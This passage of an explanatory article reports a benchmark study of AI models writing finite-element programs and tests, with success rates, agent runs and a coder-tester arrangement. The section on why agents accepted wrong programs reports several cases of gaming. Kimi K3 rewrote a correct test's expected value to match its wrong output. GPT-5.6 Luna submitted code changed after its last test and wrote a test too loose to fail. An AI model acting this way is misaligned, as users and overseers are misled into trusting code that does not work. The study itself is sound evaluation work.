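| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a program must match the reference on every input, while a set of tests can earn partial credit. But the models rank differently on the two tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs but ranked eighth of the 15 at writing tests. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third at writing tests, although barely half of its programs were correct.

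The difference is larger on individual tasks. When asked to calculate how a thin plate bends, with all the component functions supplied, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program every time, but none of its tests succeeded. Another task asks for the formulas that describe how a small triangular piece of such a plate can bend. Only 4 of the 75 programs from all models were correct, and none of those came from GPT-6 Astra, yet all of its tests succeeded. A tester can sometimes check properties that the right answer must have without being able to produce that answer.

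These scores may overstate how well models test code in practice. The benchmark provides each test's name and a description of what it should check, so the model only has to write the test. An agent working alone also has to decide what to test.

### Being right every time

A user who can't recognize a wrong program needs a model that is right every time. Hamdi and colleagues therefore report two figures. One is pass@3, the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. The other is Pass^3, the estimated chance that all three succeed. If c of n attempts at a task were successful,

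Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

where C(n, 3) is again the number of ways to choose three things from n.

Suppose three of five attempts succeed. There are ten ways to choose three of the five. Only two attempts failed, so every group of three contains at least one success, and pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups contains only successes, so pass^3 is 10%.

The researchers also let six models run and revise their code. They used SimpleAgent, a basic agent they wrote, and OpenHands, a general-purpose agent with more tools and internet access. The table compares the models using SimpleAgent with the same models writing a program in one go.

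| Model | pass@3, in one go | pass@3, SimpleAgent | Pass^3, in one go | Pass^3, SimpleAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% | 85.3% | 52.4% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% | 85.3% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% | 80.6% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% | 80.0% | 14.1% | 53.5% |

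Claude Opus 5 had only a 77.1% chance of writing three correct programs in a row, so the problem is further from solved than the 96.5% makes it appear. Running code made every model more likely to succeed at least once, but it did not make GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.6 Luna more consistent.

OpenHands raised Claude Opus 5's Pass^3 slightly further, to 78.8%, the highest for any of the six models with either agent. It also cost nearly twice as much, at $74.15 for the 85 runs against $38.54. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with OpenHands on both measures, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were much less consistent with it than with SimpleAgent. Of the 510 OpenHands runs, 83 reached their limit on time or on the amount of text processed, and some failed as a result. Kimi K3 solved one task five times out of five when it answered in one go, but never with OpenHands, because all five runs reached these limits.

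### Why agents accepted wrong programs

Across both agents, 926 of the 1,020 runs ended with a submitted program, and 249 of those programs (27%) were wrong. The agent had done some checking in all 249 of these runs. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in that checking into six kinds. A run can have more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Weakness | Runs | Share | Example |
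|---|---|---|---|
| Important cases left out | 182 | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver for vibrating solids only on a unit cube |
| Only general properties checked | 175 | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric stiffness matrix and similar signs as proof that its solver was right |
| Test shares the program's mistake | 71 | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material constant in both the program and the test |
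| Test changed to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong result |
| Code changed after the last test | 15 | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered its calculation of permanent strain and submitted it untested |
| Test too loose to fail | 11 | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna set a tolerance larger than the movement it expected |

The two most common weaknesses occurred together in 137 runs. A test that uses only a unit cube, for example, can leave out an important case. A finite element program divides a solid into blocks and works out each block's stiffness by mapping a standard cube onto it. If the block is a cube lined up with the axes, the mapping only changes the scale, and the terms that describe skewing are zero, so a mistake in those terms has no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's solver passed its own tests and then failed on a grid of distorted blocks.

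GLM-5.2's solver for the same task also failed on distorted blocks. Its agent had checked that the stiffness matrix was symmetric and that the solid responded correctly when moved as a whole. A program that fails these checks is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass both, as the beam with swapped constants shows.

A stricter tolerance or a finer grid wouldn't reveal a mistake that the program and the test share. Suppose a task asks for the stress in a metal bar stretched by 0.325%. The metal has an elastic stiffness of 200,000 megapascals, begins to deform permanently at 250 megapascals, and has a hardening constant of 50,000 megapascals. If this constant means the rise in stress per unit of permanent strain, the right answer is 330 megapascals. An agent that takes it as the rise per unit of total strain gets 350. If the agent repeats the misreading when it calculates the expected answer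 by hand, the two values match exactly and the test passes. In Kimi K3's case, the program passed the agent's tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

Kimi K3's first test correctly detected a fault in its code, but the agent then changed the test's expected stress instead of fixing the code. Kimi K3 changed a correct test in this way in 10 of its 37 wrong submissions, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in none of its 26.

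The tolerance in GPT-5.6 Luna's test was so loose that a solid that didn't move at all would have passed. KernelBench's softmax problem has the same flaw, since an output of all zeros could pass. Luna's solver failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

Submitting code that was changed after the last test is the easiest of these weaknesses to prevent, because the agent's software can require a test of the exact version it submits. SimpleAgent, which produced 14 of the 15 cases, required only that the most recent run had ended without an error, whatever code that run contained. In GPT-5.6 Luna's case, the untested change made the accumulated permanent strain negative, which is impossible because the total can only grow.

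The exact shares are less certain than the examples. The researchers read more than 20 of the runs and drafted the categories, and then GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each labeled all 249 runs. The three models gave identical sets of labels for only 104 runs, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest. Agreement among the three ranged from 0.55 for tests too loose to fail to 0.88 for code changed after the last test, on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means complete agreement.

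The shares also describe only runs that ended in a wrong submission. If a wrong program passed the agent's tests, the tests must have missed something, so it isn't surprising that "important cases left out" is the most common label. Agents that submitted correct programs may have relied on general properties just as often but made no mistake for their tests to catch. Measuring how much each weakness raises the risk of a wrong submission would require the same analysis of the 677 correct ones.

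### A separate tester

If an agent tends to overlook its own mistakes, a second agent might find them. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a page from a training course, suggests running the final check in a fresh session, so that the verdict isn't "colored by the assumptions that produced the code".

Hamdi and colleagues tried a stricter version, with one model as the coder and another as the tester. Both received the task description. The tester could run the coder's program but couldn't read its source code or the coder's conversation, so it had to work out the expected answers from the task. It kept its tests from one version of the program to the next, and it sent the coder written comments and the names of the failed tests. Only the tester could approve a submission.

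| Arrangement | Correct programs | pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in one go | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, in one go | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 88.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |

The last row has the highest pass@3 and Pass^3 in the study. The better pair used Fable as the tester, although Astra had scored far higher at writing tests. The pairs differ by only four programs out of 85, so the gap may be due to chance. Writing tests in one go is also a different task from trying out a program, looking at the results and adding more tests.

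A second agent can find failures that one convincing check would miss. In one run, Fable wrote a program to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms, and Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched a known exact solution for a uniform deformation to within about 0.00000000001, which many testers would have taken as strong evidence that it was right. But when Astra tried other loads and grids, 7 of its 15 tests failed.

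After Astra's comments, Fable corrected the matrix that the solver uses to improve its guesses, and the number of failures fell to four. Astra then added a test that moved every point on the boundary by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved by that amount too, but one didn't. Fable traced the error to a wrong derivative in the formulas for the blocks. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and then the benchmark's own checks.

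The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two jobs. Neither Astra nor Fable ran alone in SimpleAgent, so the only comparison is with programs they wrote in a single attempt. Some of the gain may come from running the code and having several chances to correct it. The better pair's 85 runs cost $65.72, and Hamdi and colleagues leave a comparison at equal cost to future work. With only 17 tasks, all on finite elements, the size of the gain could be quite different for other kinds of problems.

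Having a separate agent write the tests can make results worse if the tests are poor. Tao and colleagues had one agent write a test for each SWE-bench Verified task, and a second agent could then revise the program but not the test. A Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters solved 61.2% of the tasks without tests from another agent, 57.3% with tests from a second copy of the same model, and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol.

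Most of the tests Qwen wrote were bad. Only 22.2% failed on the faulty software and passed on the correct repair, which is much the same standard FEM-Bench uses. Training raised this to 62.2%. With separately trained versions of Qwen as tester and programmer, the success rate reached 72.6%. That comparison also doesn't use equal compute, and some of the gain came from training the programmer, which had a success rate of 68.3% without any tests from the tester.

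Two agents can also misunderstand a task in the same way. In Hamdi and colleagues' experiment, the testers approved 16 wrong programs in 170 runs. Eight of these were for the triangular piece of plate, which the two pairs got right in only 2 of 10 runs. Astra and Fable had both scored 100% when they wrote tests for that task in one go, because their tests rejected every faulty program on the benchmark's list. But when the models had to choose the tests themselves, they missed the faults that a coder actually made.
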